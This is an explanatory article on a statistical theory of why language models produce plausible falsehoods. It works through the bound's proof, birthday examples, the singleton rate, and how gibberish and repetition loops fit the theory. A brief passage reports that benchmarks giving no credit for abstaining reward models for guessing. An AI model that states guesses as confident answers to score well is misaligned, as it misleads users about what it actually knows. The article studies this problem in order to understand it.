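# Hallucination as plausible falsehood: how statistical theories handle nonsense and long answers

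## The theory and its two simplifications

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, meaning a false statement that reads like a correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt ended "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. But each is a real calendar date in the requested format, and a stranger who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

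Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the text that developers train a model on. Kalai and three co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked what would happen if that text contained no mistakes. They proved that a model which matches such text in a certain statistical sense will still produce errors, and they derived a lower bound on the error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026, with nearly the same mathematics.

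Two simplifications keep the theory short. It covers only plausible outputs, which excludes gibberish. It also classifies each whole output as either valid or an error, so a biography with one false date counts as one error, just like a biography with forty.

### Base models and later training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word. They adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Multiplying the token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a base model is mathematically a probability distribution over strings. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, stresses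 that the training text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

The training text comes from a distribution p, and the base model is a distribution q. Pretraining adjusts q to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(x) over strings x drawn from p. The loss is lowest when q equals p. If p is free of errors, a model with q = p never errs either. However, developers have a large but finite sample, and nobody could collect enough text to learn p exactly, so q is an approximation.

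Developers then refine the base model in post-training, often partly to reduce hallucinations. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer. After this stage, matching p is no longer the only goal, which affects what the theorem covers.

### The is-it-valid test

Let X be the set of plausible strings, which Kalai and colleagues take to be finite. It splits into two disjoint sets, the valid strings V and the errors E. In the application to hallucinations, E holds the plausible outputs that contain at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" belongs to V. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is error-free, so the training distribution p gives E zero probability. Real training text contains mistakes, which they expect to raise error rates. The error rate, err, is the total probability that the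 base model's distribution q gives to E, which is the chance that a single output is an error.

A model can easily achieve err = 0 by always outputting "I don't know" or a random document from its error-free training sample. So a theorem that every language model errs would be false, and any useful bound must depend on how well q fits p. Kalai and colleagues derive such a bound by using the base model as a classifier.

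In the is-it-valid test, the task is to label a string as valid or as an error. With probability 1/2, the string is drawn from p and is certain to be valid. Otherwise, it is drawn from E, with every error equally likely. (The set that supplies the errors, here all of E, is called the "test errors" later.) A base model can take the test with no further training by labeling a string x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labeling it an error otherwise. Its misclassification rate is m.

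The theory also requires a quantity called the calibration gap, δ. Let T be the set of strings to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the absolute difference between q(T) and p(T). If 70% of the model's outputs fall in T but only 60% of strings from the training distribution do, δ is 0.1. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether, on days when the forecast chance of rain was above some level, the average forecast matched how often it rained. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing the fractions of training samples and model outputs that fall in T.

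A small δ is a weak requirement. Even a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over X has a δ of zero, because 1/|X| is less than 1/|E| and T is therefore empty.

Why should pretraining make δ small? Suppose one multiplies the probability of every string in T by a factor s and then rescales so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

L(q) − p(T) · log s + log(1 + (s − 1) · q(T)).

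At s = 1 the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, which means q was not at a minimum. Training should already have made this adjustment in any model flexible enough to approximate it, since the adjustment is so simple. This argument describes what optimisation should achieve and doesn't establish how close any actual model comes to it.

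Measurements also suggest that δ is small for pretrained models. The preprint reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is much less so. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) went beyond multiple choice. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, so answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, and also when a model reasoned step by step before answering. These results are indirect evidence about δ, because they compare confidence with correctness, whereas δ compares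 two total probabilities at one threshold.

### The bound, and one birthday

For any error-free p and any base model q, Kalai and colleagues prove that

**err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.**

If a base model cannot tell valid strings from random errors, it must produce errors at about twice its misclassification rate, less two corrections, |V|/|E| and δ. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and δ is small for the reasons above. The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. With no information about which strings are valid, a classifier gets half of the test wrong, while a generator is wrong almost always.

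For example, suppose the answer is one person's birthday in a fixed format, so that X consists of 365 dates, one valid and 364 errors. The base model has no information about this person and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, which is incorrect only for the right date. The right date makes up half of the test, so m = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 = 363/364. The true error rate is 364/365, which is higher by less than one part in a hundred thousand.

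Suppose "I don't know" is now a second valid string and the training distribution always gives the correct date. Four base models would then perform as follows on the same birthday.

| Output of the base model | m | δ | Lower bound on err | True err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 1/2 | 0 | 362/364 (99.5%) | 364/365 (99.7%) |
| Any date in the right 30-day month, equally often | 29/728 | 0 | 27/364 (7.4%) | 29/30 (96.7%) |
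| Always "I don't know" | 1/2 | 1 | below zero | 0 |
| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | below zero | 0 |

The second row shows that the bound is a minimum, not an estimate, and can be far below the actual error rate. A model that has narrowed the birthday to the right month is still wrong 29 times out of 30, yet the bound guarantees only about 7% errors. The bound is this low because the test draws its wrong examples from the whole year, and the model correctly rejects the 335 of the 364 that fall in other months.

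The model that always outputs "I don't know" satisfies the bound because its δ is as large as it can be. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, run the same check on three models that never err. A perfect copy of p has δ = 0, and the ratio |V|/|E| offsets any remaining misclassifications. The "I don't know" model has δ close to 1. A model that outputs random valid strings makes no mistakes on the is-it-valid test if it covers all of V. If it recites only a finite training sample, its δ equals the share of p that lies outside the sample, as long as errors outnumber training examples. It then avoids errors by modeling the language very badly, and its loss under p is infinite because it gives zero probability to valid strings that it has not seen.

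### Adding prompts

People mostly use language models by asking them things, so Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to prompts. A prompt c comes from some distribution of prompts, and each prompt has its own valid responses V_c and its own errors E_c. The base model now gives a probability to each response given the prompt. In the is-it-valid test, heads gives a prompt with a valid response from the training distribution, and tails gives a prompt with a random error for that prompt. The threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. The bound becomes

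**err ≥ 2m − (max |V_c|) / (min |E_c|) − δ,**

where the maximum and the minimum run over all prompts, and δ uses the new threshold. With a single empty prompt, this is the earlier bound again.

For birthday questions with "I don't know" as an option, the middle term is 2/364, about half a percent. But because the term is a maximum divided by a minimum across prompts, a single prompt can make it large. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the term at least 1 and the bound uninformative. Adding one yes/no question to a million birthday questions therefore makes the bound uninformative for the whole collection. The theorem holds for any distribution of prompts, so applying it to one kind of question at a time avoids this problem.

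A separate theorem, which does not need δ, covers questions with C choices and exactly one valid response. For these, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach on the test. One example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...", and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so a trigram model must treat them alike, and it is wrong at least half of the time.

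Errors of this type come from a poor model and can disappear with a better one. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts letters reliably. A better model does not help when a fact is absent from the training data.

### Facts that appear once

OpenAI's summary has a good analogy for missing facts. An algorithm trained on millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are each pet's birthday instead, it will keep making mistakes however advanced it is, because nothing in a photo indicates a birthday.

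Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about what they call arbitrary facts. Every prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of candidates and independently of all other prompts, so a model can memorise answers but cannot infer them. The training distribution gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know". Each fact can be written in only one way.

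The key quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If eight of ten training examples mention Einstein's birthday and the other two are obituaries of people who appear nowhere else, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Two of the three people are singletons, but the denominator is the number of examples, not people.

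With probability at least 99%, any training method then yields a model with

**err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(min |E_c|) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.**

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This omits the correction terms, which are not always negligible. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. As N grows, it approaches about 19.5% rather than 20%, because the middle term still subtracts half a percent.

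The errors fall on facts that never appear in the training data. A model can memorise a fact from a single mention, but facts seen once matter because they indicate how many remain unseen. This idea goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many of the birthdays in the training data turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

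The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training cannot depend on answers that are not in the data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training finished. The model's labels for every candidate date are fixed by then, and on average they are wrong for half of the test on those prompts. The general bound doubles this figure, which gives an error rate close to the probability of meeting an unseen fact.

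The floor is also close to the best that a calibrated model can do in this setting. The same proof constructs a model with δ = 0 that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen prompts, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training distribution does and picks a date at random the rest of the time. With a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%. This model also shows why putting "I don't know" into the training text does not solve the problem. The text reflects how often writers decline to answer, and that is unrelated to which facts are missing from a particular model's data.

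The result builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, summarise the theorem as showing that calibrated models hallucinate at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the probability of statements outside the training data. The 2024 theorem did not include prompts or abstention.

The singleton rate explains some real errors better than others. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Dates from obituaries have a high singleton rate, and models often get them wrong. The singleton rate is less successful at explaining invented references to books and articles. Authors publicise their work in many places, so the rate for references ought to be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict a lower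 bound, and they suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. That seems reasonable, but it means the singleton rate accounts for only some of the hallucinations people see.

### Base models only

Hallucination is not inevitable under this theory. The preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The bound rules out a model that scores badly on the is-it-valid test, has a small δ, and still avoids errors. A developer can escape the bound by accepting a larger δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this in the *Nature* article, where they say that a model should not hallucinate after alignment training and so should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

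A model can avoid errors by abstaining. When a base model spreads its probability over 365 dates, post-training can move that probability to "I don't know". The error rate then falls to zero and δ rises. The inequality still holds for the new model, as it does for any distribution over X, but there is no longer the same reason to expect a small δ. The theorem therefore explains why base models make things up, but it doesn't give an error rate for a finished chatbot. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" separately attributes the persistence of hallucinations after post-training to benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing.

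### What the authors say they leave out

Both simplifications appear in the preprint's section on limitations. Kalai and colleagues write that by considering only plausible strings their analysis "ignores the possibility of generating nonsensical strings", which the best models rarely produce. They add that the theorem still holds if nonsense is treated as a third category and counted as error. They explain that their examples are mostly single factual questions for simplicity, while hallucinations often arise with open-ended prompts such as a request for a biography. Their framework can cover these by defining a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they concede that a measure that rises with the number of errors would be the natural choice. Under the heading "A false trichotomy", they also acknowledge that the formalism ignores differences in the size of errors and in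 degrees of uncertainty.

In the *Nature* version, the note on nonsense is now a few lines in the Methods, after the proof, and begins by granting that the vast majority of strings are gibberish. The rule for long answers has moved into the main definition, where errors are plausible generations "containing one or more falsehoods". Near the start, the paper acknowledges that responses with multiple vague claims make hallucination hard to define and measure, and it uses an abstract set of errors to "side-step these definitional tangles". It cites learning theory as a precedent, since that field studies how to classify images as dogs or cats without deciding how to label a picture that contains both.

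The appeal is mathematically sound. The bound holds for any division of X into valid strings and errors, so the proof does not require defending a particular one. But anyone calculating err for a real model must choose a division, and the result can vary greatly with that choice. If a model writes a hundred biographies and each contains one wrong date among forty correct statements, its error rate under the *Nature* definition is 100%.

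## Why the bound needs a set of plausible strings

Leaving gibberish out of X matters even though the best models rarely produce any. If gibberish counts among the errors, the theorem remains true, but the lower bound can fall almost to zero for a model that is wrong nearly every time. The reason is in the proof, which is short enough to go through in full.

### The proof in steps

The threshold 1/|E| splits X into T, the strings that the base model rates above it, and B, all the others. (In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala called T the model's "high confidence set".) Every error is in either T or B, so

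err = q(errors in T) + q(errors in B).

As a classifier, the base model labels everything in T valid and everything in B an error. Its mistakes on the is-it-valid test are therefore the errors in T and the valid strings in B. If D is the probability that the test presents a given string, then

m = D(errors in T) + D(valid strings in B).

Kalai and colleagues compare the two sums one part at a time.

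Above the threshold, the comparison works string by string. Half of the test consists of errors, and all |E| of them are equally likely, so each error in T adds exactly 1/(2|E|) to m. The base model outputs that same string with a probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the string would not be in T. Each error in T therefore adds more than twice as much to err as it adds to m, which gives

q(errors in T) ≥ 2 · D(errors in T).

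This method fails below the threshold because a valid string in B adds to m but not to err. The proof compares totals instead. All training text is valid, so p(B) comes entirely from valid strings. The test presents each valid string with half its training probability, so 2 · D(valid strings in B) equals p(B).

The base model gives B nearly the same total. Since probabilities sum to 1, q(B) and p(B) differ by δ, just as q(T) and p(T) do. So q(B) is at least p(B) − δ. Only a little of this can be on valid strings. There are at most |V| of them in B, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be on errors:

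q(errors in B) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.

Adding the two inequalities gives err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ, which is the theorem.

The second half of the argument accounts for the errors of a model that fits its training text well. The model gives some true statements in the text a low probability. If δ is small, the total probability it gives to its low-rated strings, the set B, must still be about the same as their total in the training text. True strings are scarce and each gets little probability, so most of that total goes to errors. In the birthday example, every date is in B and p(B) is 1, but the right date gets at most 1/364 of the probability. Vempala explains the |V|/|E| term by saying that a model cannot hallucinate if everything is valid.

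The steps also show where the bound loses accuracy. The model that has narrowed a birthday to the right 30-day month is wrong 29 times out of 30, but the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 7%. The 29 wrong dates are all in T, and the model outputs each with probability 1/30. The proof counts each as only 1/364, because it uses only the fact that their probabilities are above the threshold. This step accounts for nearly all of the gap between the bound and the actual error rate.

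The proof needs the gap δ only when the model puts more probability on T than the training distribution does, and so leaves too little for B. If the model puts less on T, the inequality holds without subtracting δ.

With prompts, the same two comparisons work within each prompt. The threshold is 1/K, where K is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For each prompt, the valid responses with probabilities below the threshold have a total probability of at most the number of valid responses divided by K. The proof covers every prompt by using the largest number of valid responses for any prompt, so the prompted bound contains that maximum divided by the minimum number of errors.

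### Adding gibberish to the birthday example

This proof does not require the errors to be plausible, so E could contain every invalid string. Neither version of the paper works out the consequences, but the birthday example is simple enough to calculate from the definitions.

As before, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and the base model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If we add to E M gibberish strings that the model never outputs, the number of errors rises to 364 + M and the threshold falls to 1/(364 + M). When M is at least 2, the threshold is below 1/365, so the model labels every date valid and every gibberish string an error.

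This is a much better performance on the test. The model is now correct about the right date, which makes up half of the test, and about all of the gibberish. It is wrong only about the 364 wrong dates, and the test presents each of these with probability 1/(2(364 + M)). So m is 364/(2(364 + M)). The gap δ is still zero, because T now contains all 365 dates and both distributions give them a total probability of 1. The middle term is 1/(364 + M). The bound is therefore

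**err ≥ 363/(364 + M).**

| Gibberish strings among the errors (M) | Misclassification rate m | Lower bound on err | True err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 364 | 25% | 49.9% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018% | 0.036% | 99.7% |
| About 69 million | 0.00026% | 0.0005% | 99.7% |

With a million gibberish strings, the bound is about 0.0004, while the true error rate is still 364/365. A million is not extreme. The last row counts every string of lowercase letters, digits and hyphens that is not a date and is five characters long, the length of a DD-MM answer. A paragraph of text would have far more possible gibberish strings.

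The model has the same information about the birthday in the first and last rows, but the test gets easier. At first, the model must tell the right date from wrong dates, which it cannot do. With enough gibberish, it only has to tell, in effect, whether a string is a date at all, which it can do almost perfectly. The bound can only convert failures on the test into errors, so an easy test gives a weak bound.

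The same happens outside this toy case. When E contains nearly all strings up to some length, the threshold is close to the probability of producing any particular string by typing at random. Even a crude language model gives real text a higher probability than that, so nearly all valid text ends up in T and p(B) is close to zero. 2m is then roughly the share of E that lies in T. Plausible falsehoods are a negligible fraction of E, so they add almost nothing to this share even if T contains all of them. Gibberish in T adds at most the probability that the model outputs gibberish. The bound therefore guarantees almost no errors beyond the model's own gibberish, and gives almost no information about how often the model produces false birthdays.

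The restriction to plausible strings makes the bound strong by keeping the test hard. Some other theories use a similar restriction. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, start from a universe of plausible statements, of which only a tiny fraction are facts. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework does not need the restriction. As Das and Srivastava describe it, the set can contain every string up to the maximum length the model can handle, and a larger set makes the correction term smaller. But the framework assumes that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true, which is hard to accept if some are gibberish.

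### Putting nonsense in a third category

A real model can output any string, including gibberish, so a theorem about plausible strings alone leaves something out. Both versions of the paper deal with this in one sentence, and leave the reader to check that the proof survives. X now has three parts that do not overlap: nonsensical strings N, plausible errors E and valid strings V. Kalai and colleagues then change three things:

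- The error rate, err, becomes q(N ∪ E), the probability that an output is either nonsense or a plausible error.
- The test never presents a nonsensical string. Its wrong examples still come from E alone.
- All training text must be valid, so p(V) = 1. In the *Nature* article, the original theorem assumes only that p(E) = 0. With two categories this is the same condition, but with three it would let nonsense into the training text, and from there into the half of the test that is supposed to be valid.

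The threshold is 1/|E|, and |E| counts only plausible errors, so adding gibberish doesn't change the threshold or dilute the bound. In the birthday example, a million gibberish strings in N leave the threshold at 1/364, and the uninformed model still labels every date an error. Its misclassification rate stays at 1/2 and the bound stays at 363/364.

Each step of the proof still holds under the new definitions, although T and B may now contain nonsense as well as valid strings and plausible errors. Every plausible error in T is above the threshold and still adds more than twice as much to err as to m. Nonsense in T adds to err but not to m, because the test never includes it, so the inequality can only become looser.

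Below the threshold, all of p(B) is still on valid strings, since p(V) = 1. The model's total for B is still at least p(B) − δ, and valid strings can still take up at most |V|/|E| of it. The remainder is on strings that are not valid. Before, these were all plausible errors. Now some may be nonsense, but the new err counts both. Adding the two parts gives

**q(N ∪ E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.**

The right-hand side has the same form as before, and for a model that never outputs nonsense it has the same value.

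### What the extension guarantees about falsehoods

The new bound covers a larger class of outputs than hallucinations. A reader who wants to know about plausible falsehoods alone has to subtract the nonsense:

q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ − q(N).

Suppose the right-hand side of the combined bound is 0.30 and the model outputs nonsense 5% of the time. Then at least 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, or 25%, of all outputs are plausible falsehoods. Among the outputs that make sense, the share is at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%. Kalai and colleagues don't give this subtraction, but it follows directly from their extension.

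In general, no proof can avoid the need for a set of plausible strings. Suppose a model outputs five random characters from the 37 used above, with every such string equally likely. Each string has a probability of about one in 69 million, far below the threshold of 1/364. T is therefore empty, δ is zero, and the model labels the right date an error, so m is 1/2. The combined bound correctly implies that at least 363/364 of the model's outputs are nonsense or false. But nearly all of them are nonsense, and only about five in a million are wrong dates. A theorem that derived a 99.7% rate of plausible falsehoods from m and δ alone would be wrong about this model.

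For a model that has learned to write fluently, q(N) is small, so subtracting it lowers the bound only slightly. The reduction can be even smaller than the formula suggests, because only nonsense in B needs subtracting. Above the threshold, the proof matches the errors in T against plausible errors alone, so nonsense there doesn't enter the inequality, though it can affect δ. Suppose a model outputs one particular meaningless string 5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. That string is the only member of T, and the training distribution never produces it, so δ is 0.05. The combined bound on plausible falsehoods is then 363/364 − 0.05, or 94.7%, which is also the model's true rate of wrong dates. Subtracting q(N) as well would count the same 5% twice and lower the bound to 89.7%.

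### Any invalid strings can be set aside

Kalai and colleagues offer their extension as a way to handle nonsense, but the proof uses only the facts that N contains no valid strings, that the test never presents anything from N, and that err counts N along with E. Any set of invalid strings can meet these conditions, even if the strings are perfectly plausible. One can therefore choose the test errors freely from among all the invalid strings and put the rest in N, although neither version of the paper draws this conclusion.

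The choice makes a large difference for the model that always gives a date in the right month. With "I don't know" as a second valid answer and all 364 wrong dates as test errors, its bound was 27/364, or 7.4%. If only the 29 wrong dates in the right month are test errors and the other 335 go in N, the threshold rises to 1/29. The model gives each date in the month a probability of 1/30, just below the threshold, so it labels them all errors, including the right one. Its misclassification rate is 1/2 and δ is zero. The bound becomes 1 − 2/29, or 93.1%, compared with a true error rate of 96.7%.

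Everything in N is also a wrong date here, so there is no nonsense to subtract. The combined rate q(N ∪ E) is the rate of wrong dates, which is the quantity of interest. The subtraction is necessary only when N contains outputs that one does not want to count.

This also means the word "plausible" does not by itself protect the bound from dilution. The preprint's examples of errors include a misspelled greeting, "Greatings. How kan eye help?", alongside wrong letter counts and wrong birthdays. Misspellings are numerous and easy for a language model to reject. For example, replacing one letter of "birthday" with another in "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", one of the paper's valid examples, gives 200 misspelled versions. Doing this for all 365 possible dates gives 73,000 misspelled sentences, compared with 364 that are correctly spelled but false. For a model that always spells correctly but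 picks the date at random, including these misspellings among the test errors would reduce the bound from 99.7% to about 0.5%. Moving them to N restores the bound, whether or not anyone would call them nonsense.

The bound therefore needs a set of test errors that the model cannot easily distinguish from valid strings. The set must also be large compared with V. Keeping only ten of the 29 wrong dates as test errors lowers the bound for the model that gets the month right to 1 − 2/10, or 80%, and keeping only two lowers it to zero. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and test errors cannot include valid strings, so no choice of test errors makes the bound informative there.

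Changing the test errors also moves the threshold, so δ has to be small at the new one. The rescaling argument for a small δ works at any threshold. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model for which δ is zero at every threshold. It memorises the answers it has seen and gives all candidate answers to an unseen prompt the same probability. A threshold therefore puts either all of those candidates in T or none, and in both cases their total probability in T matches the training distribution's.

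With prompts, one can choose the test errors separately for each prompt. Suppose a collection mixes birthday questions, with 364 wrong answers each, and questions about a person's home town, with 10,000 wrong answers each. The smaller number sets the threshold at 1/364 for both. For each home-town question, one can then keep only 364 test errors, including every wrong town to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. There can be at most 363 such towns, since their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The threshold, the middle term and δ stay the same, while the misclassification rate rises or stays the same, so the bound is at least as strong as before.

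The theorem is an inequality about fixed distributions and involves no statistical sampling, so one may choose the test errors after training, knowing exactly which strings the model confuses. The bounds from different choices all hold at once, and the highest is the most informative. A low bound may mean only that the test was easy. For example, the 0.036% in the table comes from a model that gets the birthday wrong 364 times out of 365.

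## Nonsensical output in practice and in definitions

How much the combined bound implies about falsehoods depends on q(N), the probability of nonsense. Kalai and colleagues remark that the best models rarely produce nonsense, but they give no figure and cite no measurement, and the *Nature* version does not repeat the remark. The remark also concerns the finished chatbots people use, which sample words under restrictions, whereas the theorem is about a base model sampled from its full distribution q. Such a model can produce far more nonsense than the product built on it.

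### Sampling from the full distribution

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied what a language model writes without such restrictions. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. In pure sampling, the program draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the continuations are samples from q. A news story about unicorns in the Andes turned into one about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge." The continuation of a story about stranded whales mentioned a creature called an "umidauda".

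Holtzman and colleagues attribute nonsensical output to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that, at each step, have a low probability individually but too much in total. The chance of picking an unsuitable token at least once grows with the length of the text. If such tokens get 1% of the probability at every step, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one. At 0.1%, about 18% will. One odd word also makes another more likely, because the model has to continue from it.

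The same experiment gives some evidence about calibration. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. At a perplexity of 12, each token is about as hard to predict as a fair choice among 12 options. GPT-2's perplexity was 12.4 on human text and 22.7 on its own samples. If the calibration gap δ were zero at every threshold, the two figures would match for texts of equal length. GPT-2 must therefore have given its low-rated strings too much total probability, at least at some thresholds. The proof needs no correction for δ when the error is in this direction, so this kind of miscalibration adds nonsense without weakening the combined bound.

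Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, as a remedy. At each step, the program keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a set share, such as 95%, and draws only from that group. At 95%, perplexity fell to 13.1, closer to that of human text than with any other method they compared. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company uses top-p sampling in its Claude models "to avoid nonsensical outputs", typically with a share of 99% or 99.9%.

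The cut-off changes the model's distribution so that it fits human writing badly. Even if every token probability is accurate, up to 1% of the tokens in real text fall outside a 99% cut-off, so up to 87% of 200-token human passages become impossible to produce. The truncated model's loss on human text is therefore infinite, and the argument that training makes δ small no longer applies. So the rarity of nonsense in products is weak evidence about q(N) for the base models.

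### Loops

Cutting off too much causes repetition instead. When Holtzman and colleagues always took the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, most continuations ended in a phrase repeated over and over. Such text is rarely a plausible answer, so under the theory it would usually belong in N.

The problem has returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They varied the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked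 Google's finished Gemma 4 models for long lists, such as all 88 constellations. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, measured loops on reasoning-heavy prompts while developing a training method to reduce them.

| Source | Model and task | Choice of tokens | Outputs with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, continuing web pages | Full distribution | 0.22% |
| Holtzman and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, continuing web pages | Greedy | 73.66% |
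| Pipis and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, contest mathematics | Low temperature | 76% |
| Pipis and colleagues | Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, contest mathematics | Low temperature | 37% |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | Four Gemma 4 models, long lists | Default settings | 12% (46 of 384) |
| Liquid AI | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning-heavy prompts | Greedy | 22.9% |

These rates can't be compared across sources, because the sources define loops differently, and none measures how often loops occur in everyday use. Four of the six Gemma prompts were reworded from prompts already known to cause loops. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappears at higher temperatures and that several ordinary instruction-tuned models loop little. Still, finished models at default settings produced 46 loops in 384 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with "rarely" for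 that kind of request.

Later training can remove most loops if developers target them. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a small reasoning model looped after each training stage. The rate was 15.74% after mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, and barely changed after training on example answers. It fell to 4.32% after preference training, which automatically treated any looping answer as the one to avoid, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning that penalized repetition.

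Loops, like hallucinations, can arise when a model cannot tell the right answer from several alternatives. Pipis and colleagues prove a small result about this case. Suppose the training text takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier point 30% of the time, and the learner cannot distinguish the right step from four others. The best fit gives each of the five steps 14% and leaves restating at 30%. Greedy decoding then restates every time, because that is the most likely single option. A base model that spreads its probability over 365 birthdays has the same kind of uncertainty. If it samples a date, it probably produces a plausible falsehood, but if an easy repetition is available and the temperature is low, it can loop. Pipis and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in small models trained on an artificial graph puzzle, and their evidence for it in real models is a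 few worked examples.

The Gemma results support the same conclusion. One small model named most of the first 47 constellations correctly, then wrote "Volans" for all 41 remaining places. When Lazaridis and colleagues edited the larger models to suppress loops and allowed longer outputs, the remaining failures shifted toward endless self-correction over facts the models could not recall.

### Faults in products and unread reasoning

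The best-known cases of gibberish had little to do with what the models had learned. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began mixing Spanish and English, inventing words and repeating phrases, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024). OpenAI traced the fault to an optimisation that made the software miscalculate on certain configurations of graphics processors (*Unexpected responses from ChatGPT*, 2024). Service was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

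The corruption that Anthropic describes was subtler and lasted longer. Starting on August 25, 2025, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer in English might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers reversed the change on September 2. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the drop in quality that users reported from this bug and two others, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A measured rate of nonsense may therefore be low only because nobody tested for it.

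In August 2026, some users of xAI's chatbot Grok received nonsensical responses, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to a technical glitch. One user asked for a PDF file and received several paragraphs of disconnected words, according to Syzov's *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (2026). Reporters at TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. None of these accounts gives the share of responses that were gibberish.

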